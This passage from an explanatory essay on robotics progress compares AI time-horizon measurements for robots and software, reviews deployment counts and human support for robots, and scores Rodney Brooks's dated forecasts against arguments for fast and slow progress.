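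The robot score in the last row isn't directly comparable with the software figure, though it appears to be improving more than twice as fast, because a score can't exceed 100% while tasks can always get longer. The self-driving figure is closer to what a robot's owner would care about, because it measures how long the machine works before something goes wrong. It shows by far the slowest improvement in the table, but it covers only one company's cars, and METR considers all its estimates for individual areas noisy.

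METR did not estimate a horizon for robot arms, but it listed RLBench, a set of simulated arm tasks, among possible future experiments. It found that horizons for computer use, where a model clicks and types like a person, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate. This suggests that progress need not be slow in an area that starts late.

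A time horizon for robots would make sense only if tasks that take people longer were also harder for robots. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions whether human time is the best measure for robotics. Pushing a key into a lock takes a person two seconds but is very hard for robots, while a warehouse robot can carry shelves all day. METR found a similar problem with questions about videos, where a model's success depended only weakly on the video's length. For robots, the required accuracy or the number of contacts might predict difficulty better than time.

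### Robots at work

Counts of robots in use can mislead because most of the robots counted make few decisions themselves. Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units, but Epoch AI says most have limited autonomy. It also says the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or remotely controlled routines. A robot can do commercial work, such as welding the same joint thousands of times, without having general dexterity.

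Human help further complicates the counts. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo's driverless taxis rely on customer-service staff to take reports of faults, other staff to give the cars commands when they are stuck, and gig workers to shut doors that passengers have left open. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but Epoch AI reports that many unusual situations required a person to take over.

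Machines that do little or no handling of objects have spread the furthest. Brooks says one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in mines and similar places. Robots that handle varied objects are much rarer. Of the 11 industrial and household tasks that Epoch AI rated, only warehouse picking had reached routine commercial use. Its three navigation tasks were all at least in pilot use. Reaching for a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be ten centimetres off course.

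DYNA's towel-folding robots show what early commercial use looks like: a lot of work of one simple kind, for only ten commercial clients.

Slow robots can still be worth using. A robot that works at a third of a person's speed for 20 hours does as much as a person does in six hours and 40 minutes. But better robotic hands might change factories less than expected. Some people argue that specialised machines already do the repetitive handwork in factories, leaving people mainly with work that requires judgement. Others argue that general robots could automate small workshops that can't afford a custom assembly line. Both may be right, in which case the first large effects would come outside the car and electronics plants that buy most robots today.

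### Forecasts and how they turned out

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoid robots will learn dexterity from video, published a set of predictions with dates attached. He reviews them every year. The table lists his main robotics forecasts and how he judged them in 2026.

| Event | Forecast in 2018 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | not before 2030, but by 2040 | still open |
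| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | none yet |
| The same robot as an expensive product | not before 2030 | still open |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | not before 2028 | correct, judged early |
| Robots in use that carry packages from a vehicle into a house | not before 2028 | correct, judged early |
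| Conversational agents in use that keep long-term context and don't become repetitive | 2025 | too optimistic |

This is a good record, but "not before" forecasts are easier to get right than they look. Someone who predicted "not before 2100" for every event would have a perfect record so far. The 2040 date for dexterous hands is a stricter test, because slow progress could prove it wrong. Brooks also judges his own forecasts and has founded several robot companies, including one that sells warehouse robots without humanlike hands.

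Brooks's newer forecast is harder to score, because he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his prediction that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also wrote that learning methods had failed to speed up progress with jointed hands. Three months later, Generalist reported 99% on boxes and phones. That result shows that learning methods are improving useful handling, but it doesn't directly refute Brooks, because a robot can fold a box without a humanlike hand.

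Robot developers disagree about how soon humanoids will be useful. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects its robots to be in 10% of US households (roughly 13 million homes) by 2030. But Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

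Brooks responds to the 10% forecast by saying that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. That seems exaggerated, since tablet computers reached a tenth of American adults within about two years. But tablets worked when people bought them, whereas Brooks says all current plans for humanoids in homes involve a remote operator.

Forecasts about software have sometimes erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast made when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Its median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous record-holder appeared. The forecast already looked too low, though it may be hard to score because METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier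 AI Models*, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### What sets the pace

People who expect fast progress argue that robotics is becoming an application of general models, so robots will improve whenever those models do. The "bitter lesson" in the title of Leet and colleagues' paper is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The paper's results support this to some extent, since scores rose quickly on the same robot, without better hands.

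Results with trained policies show the same trend. Epoch AI describes a Toyota Research Institute study in which a broadly trained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task. The study included 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. *ScaleVLA* (2026) attached a robot controller to a model with 552 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of most VLAs. On a real plugging task, the system's successful trials took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 132 for a version of π0.5. It took longer to compute each movement but aligned and inserted the plug 28% faster.

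General models may also reduce the need for people to record demonstrations. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a general model gets examples of successful attempts and corrections, then performs the task itself. This produces new recordings for training a smaller policy, and agents such as those in ENPIRE can then run the training. Together these steps could form a loop in which better models produce better robot data with less human work.

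It is less clear whether general models are learning the fine motion itself. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that they can generate joint movements to some extent, but tend to move the robot by similar amounts regardless of how long the movement should last. This matters little for stacking bowls but is a serious problem for catching a ball.

The case for slower progress is that robots are harder to improve than software agents. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* names four conditions that helped software agents improve, among them cheap test environments that developers can copy, reset and run in parallel, and argues that all four are weaker for physical robots. It also cites a rule proposed by Wei in 2025 that the easier it is to verify success at a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

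According to Leet and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested Astra in simulation on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, where it beat all 40 published entries by robot policies. On real arms, however, Zhang's team stopped after 33 recorded trials because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the hardware. By contrast, when a coding agent crashes a program, its developers can restart it at once at almost no cost.

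Proving that a robot is reliable also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it has to succeed about 3,000 times in a row. At five minutes per attempt, that takes 250 hours, and a major change to the model may mean starting again. A hundred robots could finish in two and a half hours, so the main constraint is money. Covering a variety of objects is harder, because 3,000 successes with one cup are weak evidence that the robot can handle other cups. Even for software, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths.

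Manufacturing and adoption add further delays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use after it first works well, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 he saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. By August 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. His answer is weak because a list of slow technologies doesn't show whether newer ones spread faster.

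His own scorecard has a better argument, based on launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. They grew by 38% a year for eight years, which surprised him and which he considers very fast for complex hardware. At that rate, the number of launches doubles in a little over two years, whereas the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. A company with 1,000 home robots growing at 38% a year would have about 13,000 after eight years and would need nearly 30 years to reach 13 million. New products often grow faster than that at first, but a forecast of 13 million by 2030 requires vastly faster growth.
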